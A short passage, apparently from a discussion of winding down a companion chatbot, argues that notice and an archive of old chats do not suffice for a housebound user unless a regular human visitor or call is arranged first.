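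A month's notice and a file of old chats would make the ending gentler for the housebound woman, but they wouldn't be enough. Somebody would have to arrange a regular visitor or a weekly call before she lost the chatbot, and if nobody can, step 4 fails for her.
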